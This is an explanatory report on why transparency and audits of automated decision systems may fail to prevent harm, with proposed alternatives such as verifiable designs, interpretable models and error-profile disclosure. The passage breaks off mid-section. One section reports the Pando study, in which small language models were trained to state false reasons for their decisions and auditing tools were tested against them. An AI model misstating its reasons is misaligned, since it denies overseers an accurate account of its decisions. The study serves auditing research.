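# Why transparency and after-the-fact audits may not prevent harm from automated decisions, and what else is proposed

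## Automated decisions, transparency and auditing explained

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or produces scores or rankings that largely determine those decisions. Banks use them to approve loans, tax authorities to choose which returns to examine, governments to allot visas and welfare payments, and employers to sort job applications. A system's operator is the company or agency that runs it and is responsible for its decisions.

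The two usual checks on operators are transparency and audits. Transparency means giving outsiders information about a system's code, data, rules, results or reasons for a decision. An audit is a structured test or review of a system against a stated standard, usually once the system exists or is in use. Both produce knowledge about the system, but several scholars argued in 2016 and 2017 that this knowledge often does not prevent harms such as wrongly refused loans.

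### What counts as an automated decision

Legal definitions differ over how much a human may do before a decision stops being automated. Canada uses a broad definition for federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software counts if it gives an officer a score or a summary, even if the officer makes the final decision.

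California's rules for businesses are narrower. The California Privacy Protection Agency applies them to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to National Law Review, they don't cover a company whose trained reviewers actively analyse the software's output together with other relevant information. So a score that an officer reads before deciding always meets the Canadian definition, but meets the Californian one only if the officer does no real reviewing. The duties on significant decisions begin on January 1, 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025).

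The rule inside a system can come from a programmer or from data. Suppose a lender's programmer writes a rule to approve a loan if the applicant's monthly income is at least four times the repayment and the applicant hasn't missed a payment in the past year. Anyone who reads the rule can work out by hand whether a given applicant will be approved.

Suppose instead that the lender gives a learning program the records of 50,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or not. The program searches for the combination of income, postcode, length of employment and other details that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who didn't, and stores it as a set of numerical weights, called the trained model. Nobody wrote this rule, and it may change when the lender adds new records. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that the source code of such a system reveals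 the learning method but not the rule learned from the data.

The Canadian guide treats both kinds as automated decision systems. It excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because that software doesn't replace anyone's judgment.

### Forms of transparency

The simplest form of transparency is notice of use, where the operator tells people that software is involved in the decision. Canada's directive requires a plain-language notice for all but the lowest of its four impact levels. A second form is giving reasons to the person affected. When a Canadian department refuses someone a benefit using a system with more serious effects, it must explain in plain language how and why it reached that decision.

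Operators can also publish code. The directive requires departments to release custom source code that the government owns, unless it processes highly classified data or would be exempt from disclosure under access-to-information law. The public may never see code that a private vendor owns, though the vendor must give the department a copy.

Publishing data is rarer and harder. Calls for transparency often focus on a model's variables and their weights, but Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that they must also cover the data the operator trained the model on. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2016) wrote that outsiders who obtained the algorithm for Facebook's News Feed would know nothing without the users' data, and that demanding this data would violate the users' privacy.

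Public registers collect short descriptions of many systems in one place. In the United Kingdom, agencies fill in a standard template on how and why they use a tool, and a central repository holds the records, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The government made the register mandatory for central departments in 2024. By May 2025 it held 59 records, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official blog Data in Government. A later count in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* reached 136 records from 73 public bodies.

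In all five forms, outsiders can read only the information the operator supplies.

### Forms of audit

Audits differ mainly in what the auditor can see. An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and see the outputs, but not how the system produces them. Testing of this kind is older than decision software. Kroll and colleagues cite a 1991 study by the legal scholar Ian Ayres of price negotiations at car dealers, in which women and members of minorities got worse prices than white men even when they used the same bargaining strategy. To test software this way, an auditor submits pairs of applications that differ in one respect and compares the results.

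Researchers, journalists and consumer groups mostly work this way, because they can do so with little or no help from the operator. Consumer Reports (2022) sees a vital role for these public-interest audits as long as no law requires independent audits, but notes that imperfect access limits them. Users can also take part, an approach Hacohen (2023) explores in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*.

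White-box access means that the auditor can also inspect the code, the trained model and the data. The auditor can run every test that an outsider could, and can see from the code which inputs are likely to change the result. This access requires the operator's consent or a legal power, so the people who have it are the operator's own engineers, audit firms that the operator hires, and public authorities. Canada's government, for example, reserves the right to test proprietary systems that its departments use, and to bring in outside parties to do so.

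A third kind of audit reviews past decisions. The auditor analyses the record of real applicants and what the system did with them, rather than invented test cases. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post by a practising auditor on the blog mathbabe, describes this as standard work. The company hands over its historical data, or a regulator insists on it, and the auditor uses all of it. The post responds to an academic paper's claim that black-box auditors must rely on rules of thumb and so miss the unusual inputs that cause unusual behaviour. A full history answers much of that objection because it contains any unusual cases that have already occurred, but it can't contain those that haven't. It is also only as good as the operator's record-keeping. Kroll and colleagues warn that log files are ordinary files, which anyone with access can rewrite.

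### Checks before and after the decision

An ex ante check takes place before the system makes decisions, and an ex post check afterwards. Canada's directive requires both. Before launch, departments must have a process for testing the data and the model for unintended bias. After launch, they must monitor outcomes on a schedule and tell people how they can challenge a decision. An audit can take place before or after launch, though most need a finished system to examine.

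An early check alone does not guarantee safety. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, was approved for use on patients based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug then allowed unsafe doses, and Kroll and colleagues count six accidents and three deaths.

Any check, whether early or late, can address whether the operator followed the rule it announced, whether that rule is acceptable, or both. Following the announced rule is called procedural regularity, which means that the operator applied the same rule, fixed in advance, to everyone.

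Whether a rule was followed and whether it is fair are separate questions. An official who runs a visa lottery could repeat the random draw until a favoured name wins, in which case the published rule, however fair, would not have decided the outcome. A housing agency could apply the same rule to every applicant, but that rule could be to reject everybody from a certain postcode. Kroll and colleagues put the question of regularity first because studying a rule's properties is useless if nobody can establish that the rule produced the decisions.

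Judging whether an automated system is acceptable requires a standard from outside the system. Engineers would like a specification, a precise statement of what the system is supposed to do, but laws are often vague, sometimes deliberately. boyd also doubts that society has settled what it wants. Fairness might mean giving everyone equal opportunity or working against existing inequality, and access to the code can't settle which.

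### Two measures of unequal outcomes

Part of the second question can be answered by calculating two simple measures. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and the lender accepts 60 from A and 50 from B.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by that of the most favoured group:

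0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83

Equal treatment in this sense gives a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1. The measures can diverge, especially when acceptance is rare. If the lender accepted only 15 people from A and 5 from B, the gap would still be 0.10, but the ratio would fall to 0.33, meaning members of B would have a third of A's chance of being accepted. When someone reports only one of the two figures, their choice affects how bad the disparity looks.

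An auditor can calculate either figure without the code, using only the outcomes and each applicant's group. But neither depends on whether the decisions were correct. A lender could bring the gap to zero by refusing ten creditworthy people from group A.

Cofone and Strandberg (2026) look at the types of error a system makes and how its outcomes vary across groups. They use these patterns to detect operators who put private benefits ahead of the public interest. When the patterns suggest an operator is doing this, they argue, the law should require disclosure even if the operator has trade secrets to protect or fears that people will game the system.

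### From information to prevention

Between a disclosure or an audit report and a harm that does not happen lie five steps, and all of them must succeed.

1. Someone produces the information.
2. The information is accurate, and describes the system actually in use.
3. Someone understands it.
4. That person can act on it, through an appeal, a lawsuit, a regulator's order or plain public pressure.
5. The correction comes in time, before the harm has happened or become permanent.

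A legal duty does not guarantee even the first step, disclosure. In the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*, the official in charge of the UK register said that ministers' agreement did not mean teams would file their records at once. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that, a year after AI transparency statements became compulsory in Australia, many federal bodies had failed to make theirs easy to find or informative. The US Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency fell short of even the Trump administration's minimal standards, according to Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026).

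If a system updates its rule after every decision, any description of the rule is out of date as soon as the operator publishes it. People also may not understand a system even when they can see its code. boyd gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered the widely used OpenSSL software in 2011. The code was public, expert programmers worked with it regularly, and everyone agreed on what it should do, but nobody noticed the flaw for about two and a half years.

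The fourth step often fails for the person with the most at stake. Someone refused a loan can examine only their own case, but a pattern of discrimination is visible only across many cases.

How much the last step matters depends on the decision, because a successful appeal can reverse a brief loss but not a permanent one. Canada's directive sorts systems into four levels, from those whose effects are reversible and brief to those whose effects are "irreversible and perpetual". It requires the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve systems at the top level before they may operate.

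Small failure rates add up along such a chain. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about 59 times in 100. Disclosure can also work by deterrence, when an operator behaves better because it expects scrutiny. But an operator has little reason to expect trouble if it knows nobody will understand the information or be able to use it. Each later section examines one or more of these steps.

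### Two arguments from 2017

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to make automated decisions accountable. It is insufficient because even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do, and because publishing a program does not prove that the operator used it in a particular case. It is unnecessary because an operator can use cryptographic and other tools to prove selected facts about a system while keeping the rest secret. Disclosure sometimes does damage, for example when tax cheats learn which signs of evasion the authorities look for. The group proposes that designers build systems from the start to leave trustworthy evidence, which overseers can examine later. In a short version of the argument, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) still see a role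 for openness and testing, provided that designers have prepared the system for them. They also acknowledge that proving procedural regularity does not make the rule a good one.

In *Black Box Tinkering*, the legal scholars Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren (2017) start from enforcement algorithms, the software that online platforms use to find and remove material that may infringe copyright. They argue that the public cannot hold such systems to account by passively reading disclosures, because there is too much to read, the criteria are hidden in code, the algorithms change with the data, and the private companies that run them have few duties to disclose anything. They say the public should instead interact with the systems through what they call black box tinkering, in which outsiders experiment on a live system with inputs they control to learn how it behaves. According to the entry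 *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)* in the research catalogue Copyright Evidence, they tried this on Israeli platforms with purpose-made clips. Unlike the designs that Kroll and colleagues favour, tinkering does not need the operator's cooperation. But it gives outsiders only black-box access, which Kroll and colleagues rank as the least powerful way to verify what a system does.

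## What published code and data can and cannot show

Suppose an operator publishes its source code, trained model, training data and a record of every decision, and an experienced programmer has plenty of time to study them. Kroll and colleagues argue that even this reader often can't establish how the system behaves. Reading and testing may fail to verify software that its designers didn't build to be verified. A random step may give a different result when the reader repeats it. If the system keeps changing, the published version soon differs from the one making decisions. They also object that operators must keep some criteria secret to prevent gaming, but that doesn't apply here because everything is already public.

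### Reading code and running it

Static analysis means studying a program's code without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the program and observing what it does.

Reading the code can settle a question for every possible applicant at once. The lender's rule about income and missed payments, for example, has two conditions, so there are four kinds of applicant, and the reader can see that the program approves only one kind. Someone who could only run the program would have to guess where the dividing lines were. Reading also makes testing more useful, because if the code shows that the program treats a whole class of applicants alike, one test is enough to learn the result for all of them.

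Larger programs are much harder to read. According to boyd, hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on OpenSSL, the software that contained the Heartbleed flaw. The flaw came from a common programming error that gave improper access to the program's memory, and the project's own review missed it. Kroll and colleagues add that the best commercial tools for finding this type of error also missed it, because the flaw's structure differed slightly from what their makers had expected.

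Heartbleed was an accident, and a programmer who hides a flaw on purpose can make it harder to find. Entrants in the annual Underhanded C Contest write simple programs that secretly misbehave, for instance by miscounting votes, but whose source code looks innocent to other programmers. Hidden entry points in Juniper's network security products also went undetected for years, despite expert review.

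The code alone may not determine what a program does. Most programs rely on other software, and the same line can have a very different effect with a different version of that software. A program may also behave differently depending on the time of day or the files on the computer. Anyone reviewing the code therefore also needs the whole environment in which it runs.

Running the program avoids some of these problems, but the number of possible inputs creates another. An application form with ten yes-or-no questions allows 1,024 combinations of answers, and one with thirty allows more than a billion. Tests can cover only a small fraction of these, and without the code, a tester can't be sure that an untested applicant would get the same result as a very similar tested one.

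### Rice's theorem

Better tools would find more errors, but there is a mathematical limit on what any tool can do. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns a program's behaviour, meaning what it does with its inputs, not how its code is written. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

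The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. If one could, someone could use it to write a program that takes another program's text, checks whether that program finishes when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, this new program would finish if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible.

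Now suppose somebody invents a checker that can always tell whether a program ever approves an applicant. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Approve whoever has applied.

If M finishes on w, the new program approves everyone. If M runs forever, the new program approves nobody, because it never reaches the second step. The checker's result for the new program would therefore show whether M finishes on w, which Turing proved no algorithm can always determine. So the checker can't exist. The same argument works for another property if the second step is replaced with a program that has that property. If a program that never answers already has the property, the second step is replaced with a program that lacks it.

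The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't rule out verifying a particular program. Anyone can verify the lender's two-condition rule in a minute. A tool can work reliably on a restricted class of programs, such as those without open-ended loops, or it can return "don't know" in the hard cases. Kroll and colleagues give examples of software designed to be checked. Some programming languages make the Heartbleed error impossible, and aviation engineers have used related techniques to ensure that guidance software never crashes.

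Kroll and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless someone designed it to guarantee that property. This doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, because a short program may be easy to verify even if its author never thought about verification. The claim is more plausible for large programs, where the obstacle is the amount of work. Most trained scoring models present the same obstacle. They perform a fixed series of calculations and always finish, so the halting problem doesn't apply, but the series may be far too long for anyone to follow.

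### Random steps and changing systems

Some systems make random choices for good reasons. A lottery shares out scarce places among equally deserving people, and random inspections keep tax evaders unsure whether they will be caught.

Computers often calculate random numbers from a starting value, called a seed, which many programs take from the clock. Kroll explains on a London School of Economics blog that a reviewer could confirm that a lottery program calls for a random selection, but could not reproduce the selection, because it might have depended on the time, network traffic or somebody's mouse movements. Even with all the code, the reviewer might be unable to confirm that the right person won.

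A dishonest official could rerun a lottery until a friend wins. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 50 places. The friend's chance in each draw is 1 in 200, so the official would need about 200 draws on average, which a computer can run very quickly. The published code would be the code that ran, and the final list would be a valid result of that code. Saving the seed would let a reviewer repeat the winning draw, but wouldn't reveal the earlier draws that the official threw away. Preventing this requires a system in which the official can't choose the seed or draw again.

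Systems that change with use cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a lender's program raises its cut-off score by one point whenever a borrower defaults, and lowers it by one point whenever a borrower repays. An applicant with a score of 640 might be accepted on Monday and refused on Tuesday, although nobody has changed the code. To check the refusal, a reader would need to know the cut-off at the time, which depends on every earlier default and repayment. Kroll and colleagues point out that reproducing such a system's behaviour requires a record of when and how it interacted with the world, as well as its code and data. An operator could keep a dated copy of every version, which would help people check past decisions but not predict future ones.

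### What researchers can learn from a trained model

The source code of a learning system contains the learning method but not the rule it learns. So two banks could run identical code on their own loan records and get quite different rules.

Publishing the trained model fills part of this gap. Readers can enter any applicant's details and get the same score the operator would get. They can also change one detail at a time to see what would have reversed a refusal. But each test covers only one applicant, and a model with hundreds of inputs and many thousands of weights provides no general rule that a lawyer could compare with a statute.

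Interpretability researchers try to recover all or part of such a rule. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017) describes a method for measuring how much each variable contributed to an outcome such as a refused loan. Researchers now also look for the steps inside a neural network that produce a result, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much these tools help when the right answer is known. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model learned a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. The researchers trained some models to give their true reasons, some to give false ones, and some to give none.

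A more capable language model then acted as the auditor. It received ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote a guess at the rule. A second model applied this guess to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of those decisions it predicted correctly.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
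|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input, helped by a few percentage points, as did a related method called relevance patching. The last two tools, which look for meaningful features and chains of computation inside the network, gave no reliable benefit. Asking the model for its reasons worked best when the reasons were true and did slight harm when they were false, but a real auditor wouldn't know whether they were true.

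The tools were better at finding which facts mattered than at recovering the whole rule. When models gave no reasons, the auditor scored 78.4 out of 100 at identifying the relevant facts with relevance patching, against 61.6 without any tool. But when the hidden rule used four facts, even the best method predicted only about 61% of decisions, while always giving the same answer would have been right 50 to 60% of the time. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, their rules were artificial, and their auditor couldn't choose which cases to examine. Still, four facts is very few for a loan decision, and a real rule would rarely be so simple.

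*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, take far more resources to produce as models grow, and fall clearly short of guaranteeing that a model is safe. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that attributing a behaviour to a small set of components inside a model, as researchers often do, can mislead if basic validity checks are missing. *Position* (2026) examines ten interpretability papers and argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. An auditor can therefore use interpretability tools to decide what to test next, but shouldn't treat their output as proof of why someone was refused.

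### The case for requiring simple models

If nobody can read complex models reliably, operators could use models that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this in high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. The second model can't match the first in every case, because if it did, the operator could use it instead. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten.

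Even an explanation that predicts the decisions well may give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a model predicts future arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce its predictions using race. A defendant given that explanation would be led to think that race was the reason, although the original model never used it.

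Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of a short rule. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

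A computer found this rule from data by minimising the sum of two quantities:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, the program adds another rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best short list is a hard computation, but it took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

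COMPAS is limited evidence against complex models. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests it would be readable if the company published it. The example shows that a secret score may be no better than a simple public one, but not that a short rule can match the best models that learn from hundreds of variables.

Later comparisons give Rudin partial support. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) cite strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. They tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets but did not include opaque models. They found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so a lender can't know in advance which method will work best. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), models that add up a separate contribution from each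 variable remain competitive with neural networks on spreadsheet-like data, particularly when the dataset is small. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a neural network designed to be readable matched opaque models on some datasets and fell slightly behind the best on another.

*No silver bullet* points out that there is no rigorous definition of a readable model and argues that supposedly interpretable models need explaining too. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that equally accurate readable models can contradict one another, and that those using very few variables can be unfair to rare groups. An operator could therefore pick whichever equally accurate model suited it and publish that model truthfully and in full.

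In medicine, a less accurate model can harm patients. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's main proposal partly allows for this, because it would ban an opaque model only where a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would let companies sell opaque models but make them report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

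### When a ban on complex models makes sense

A stricter rule would ban complex models even when they are more accurate. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) use an economic model in *Unpacking the Black Box* to work out when such a ban would be worthwhile. In the model, a regulator oversees a lender whose interests differ from its own. For example, the regulator might care more than the lender does about gaps between groups or losses in a recession.

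The regulator can either restrict the lender to a simple formula with a few variables, which the regulator can read and control completely, or allow any model and examine only a simple description of it. The description is a linear regression, which finds the weights on a few chosen variables that best reproduce the model's scores. The regulator sets the weights that the description must show, and the lender is free to choose everything the description leaves out.

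The mathematics depends on several assumptions. The lender wants its predictions to be as accurate as possible, measured by the average squared error. The regulator wants scores close to its own ideal, and it knows the statistical pattern in the data as well as the lender does. Call the lender's ideal score L and the regulator's R. For any score, let "leftover" mean the average squared error that remains after the best linear fit on the few chosen variables. If the regulator uses the same variables under both options, allowing complex models is better for the regulator exactly when:

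leftover(L − R) < leftover(R)

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the description does not capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's own ideal that a simple formula does not capture.

In a simple example, a regulator can examine how a lender's complex model treats past defaults, but not how it treats home-equity credit, which is borrowing against the value of a house. The two are assumed to be unrelated. The regulator wants to deduct 6 points from anyone with home-equity credit, because such borrowers may struggle in a recession. If the regulator bans complex models, the lender uses a simple formula that ignores this credit, so these borrowers score 6 points higher than the regulator wants. If the complex model would deduct 2 points, their scores would be only 4 points too high without the ban, so the ban makes things worse. But if the model would add 2 points,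 their scores would be 8 points too high, and the regulator should prefer the ban.

A ban therefore makes sense when the disagreement is large and hard to detect, or when a simple formula loses little. If the two sides disagree only about which population matters, a ban has no benefit in this model. For example, a hospital may care about its own patients and a software company about the average patient, but both want an accurate prediction for each person, which a flexible model can provide.

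When complex models are allowed, the regulator must also choose what to examine. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best variables to examine are those that reveal the disagreement, rather than those that explain most of the model's behaviour. If the regulator is worried about gaps between groups, it should look at how the model uses the variables most closely related to group membership.

The test used about 300,000 credit records of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model could use 518 variables, while the simple one was a linear formula with five. Applicants were approved if their predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The approval gap in the table is the demographic parity gap between majority and minority applicants.

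| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with limits on a general description | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with limits on a targeted description | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

With the targeted description, the complex model was more accurate than the simple one and much more equal. This is good evidence against forcing lenders to use very short linear formulas. It is weaker evidence against Rudin's position, because the comparison didn't include the best readable models, and Rudin's main proposal would permit a complex model that was more accurate than every readable one. The result also depends on a regulator that knows what it wants and can calculate the weights that would achieve it.

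*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) argues that a requirement to use simple models is rigid because it applies before anyone has seen what a model learns from the data. A regulator could instead inspect the finished model and judge the lender's conduct before the lender uses the model and anyone is harmed. But this inspection may require the training data and a detailed study of a complex model, so a regulator with little money may find it cheaper to wait and measure the results.

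## What people do with disclosed information

An applicant who learns how a lender scores people may use the knowledge to challenge a wrong refusal or become a safer borrower. Both improve the lender's decisions. But the applicant may also find an easy way to look like a safer borrower without becoming one, which makes the decisions worse. Operators often cite this risk, known as gaming, as a reason for secrecy.

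### How applicants respond to a known cut-off

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model gaming as a two-move game. The operator publishes its rule, then each person decides whether to change the details that the rule uses. Changes take money or effort, so people make the least demanding one that would get them accepted, or none if it would take more than acceptance is worth to them. The operator wants its decisions to match what people deserved before they changed anything.

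Their example is a school that knows pupils do better if their parents own many books. The number of books would help the school choose pupils until parents found out and filled their attics with unread books.

The same reasoning works for a score. Suppose a favourable decision is worth v to an applicant and each extra point costs c. Moving up by d points is worthwhile if c × d is less than v, so the longest worthwhile move is v/c. If a loan is worth $1,000 and a point costs $20:

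$1,000 ÷ $20 = 50 points

If the lender accepts scores of 700 and above, everyone who starts between 650 and 700 has a reason to raise their score to 700. Someone at 690 pays $200 to do so, and someone at 655 pays $900. Someone at 640 would have to pay $1,200, so they do nothing.

The lender could raise the cut-off to 750, which only people who start above 700 would find worth reaching. It would then accept almost the same people as if nobody had gamed the rule. But those who start between 700 and 750 would have to pay to qualify for a loan they already deserved. If their scores are evenly spread, they would pay about $500 each on average.

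*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this burden on individuals and shows that gaming can be easier for one group than for another. If each point costs members of group B $40, they can raise their scores by only 25 points. Because the lender raised the cut-off to counter gaming, they now need a starting score above 725, while people who pay $20 a point need only a little over 700.

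An operator can often do better than guess at a new cut-off. When the cost of a change follows a fairly simple pattern, as the price of extra books does, Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for finding a rule that is almost as accurate as any published rule can be. They also prove that no fast method can find even an approximate answer for arbitrary costs if P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, is true. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and their estimates of the costs were wrong. So a rule can still work after it is published if the operator knows roughly what it costs people to change their details.

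Secrecy is simpler and can be very effective. Suppose applicants know only that the cut-off is one of the 100 scores from 650 to 749, all equally likely. An extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by one in 100, which is worth $10. The point costs $20, so nobody buys any. But Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. In this example they would need only seven decisions on well-chosen scores, because each one can halve the range of possible cut-offs.

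### Gaming and real improvement

A hidden cut-off also discourages people from improving. A change counts as gaming if it doesn't alter the quality the operator is trying to measure. A job applicant who takes a course in the software the job requires becomes a better candidate, while inventing work experience only makes an applicant look like one.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, add that people can use disclosure to correct a system's errors. They discuss a CV-screening program developed at Amazon that systematically disadvantaged women. A qualified woman who removed signs of her sex from her CV would be no more qualified than before, but the program's result would change to the right one.

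People tend to game a decision when gaming is cheaper than improving. If faking a point costs $20 and earning one costs $35, an applicant who is 20 points short will pay $400 to fake them rather than $700 to earn them, although either would be worth it for a $1,000 loan. According to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), models of a single decision offer no way to prevent this without outside help such as subsidies. The paper instead models a series of levels, where favorable decisions move people up and unfavorable ones move them down. With the right design, someone who plans ahead does best by improving honestly, even though gaming remains cheaper at each level. That could suit a bank that reviews its customers every year, but not an agency that decides on a visa once.

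Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The system measures the desired quality loosely enough to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change.
3. Changing them costs people less than they gain.
4. The change improves their result without making them more deserving.

Given these conditions, an operator can safely publish a lot. Applicants can't change their age or criminal record, or the system's goal, model type or training data. In a model with hundreds of variables, they may not be able to tell which combination of changes would help.

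The conditions for gaming a system do sometimes hold. Eli Talbert, a data scientist at the US Defense Department, points out in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* that an industry now helps people raise their credit scores without becoming more creditworthy, and another does the same for websites' search rankings. Talbert would withhold a system's details from the people subject to its decisions when they have strong incentives to game it, the skill to work out how it responds, and a gap to exploit between what it measures and its goal. Regulators, auditors and approved researchers would still get the details.

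### When secrecy serves the operator

Operators are poor judges of whether the danger of gaming is real. Cofone and Strandburg treat them as agents who make decisions on the public's behalf but also have their own interests. An agency that must provide a service to everyone it approves saves money by wrongly refusing people. Officials may work hard to avoid releasing a defendant who reoffends but neglect the less visible mistake of detaining someone unnecessarily. A company may spend too little on accuracy. Operators would not give these motives as reasons for secrecy, so they have an incentive to exaggerate the risk of gaming or the value of their trade secrets.

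The main argument for trade secrecy is that companies won't invest in new systems if rivals can copy them for free. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weak when a government builds its own system or orders one to its own design, because the public has already paid for the work. It is stronger when an agency buys a standard commercial product. Even then, the secret may last much longer than the investment justifies. The law normally limits trade secrets by letting rivals take a product apart to learn how it works, but they can't easily do that with a scoring system that one operator runs in private.

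New York City assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random lottery numbers. Officials cite trade secrecy and the risk of parents gaming the process as reasons not to disclose it, although parents cannot change the lottery numbers.

Cofone and Strandburg start with a system's error profile to decide when the law should require disclosure. A false positive is a favourable decision that the person didn't deserve, and a false negative is an unfavourable one they didn't deserve. For any system that matters to society, they would make operators publish the rates of both errors and how outcomes vary between groups. Publishing these figures wouldn't help applicants game the system or competitors copy it. How much more the operator must explain would then depend on the pattern in the figures.

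| Error pattern | What it suggests | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind, in any group | The operator probably designed the system well | Real concerns about gaming and innovation can settle what else to disclose |
| Many errors of both kinds, in all groups | The operator probably neglected quality | The operator must justify using the system, and secrecy is hard to defend |
| A moderate number, evenly balanced | The operator may have spent too little | Further checks, especially if the people affected have little influence |
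| A moderate number, mostly of one kind | The operator may be avoiding the errors that cost it most | The operator must justify the imbalance and disclose enough to test its explanation |
| More errors, or a different balance of errors, in one group | The operator may be biased or neglecting that group | The law should presume that more disclosure is due unless the operator shows otherwise |

An average error rate can hide the last pattern. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system that is wrong for 10% of people overall, but for 3% of group A and 35% of group B. These figures are consistent if group B is about 22% of the people the system judges.

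An imbalance between the two kinds of error may be justified. Wrongly refusing food aid to a hungry family is worse than wrongly granting it to one that could manage without, so a good system might wrongly grant aid much more often than it wrongly refuses it. The proposal allows an imbalance but asks operators to explain it.

Measuring the errors is harder, because operators who knew the right decision in every case wouldn't need the system. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, or checking later how past decisions turned out. But a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so wrongful refusals are the errors it can count least reliably. The operator also usually holds the records needed to calculate the error rates. Their test is therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for proving that an operator has behaved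 badly.

### Legal rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found she wasn't creditworthy enough.

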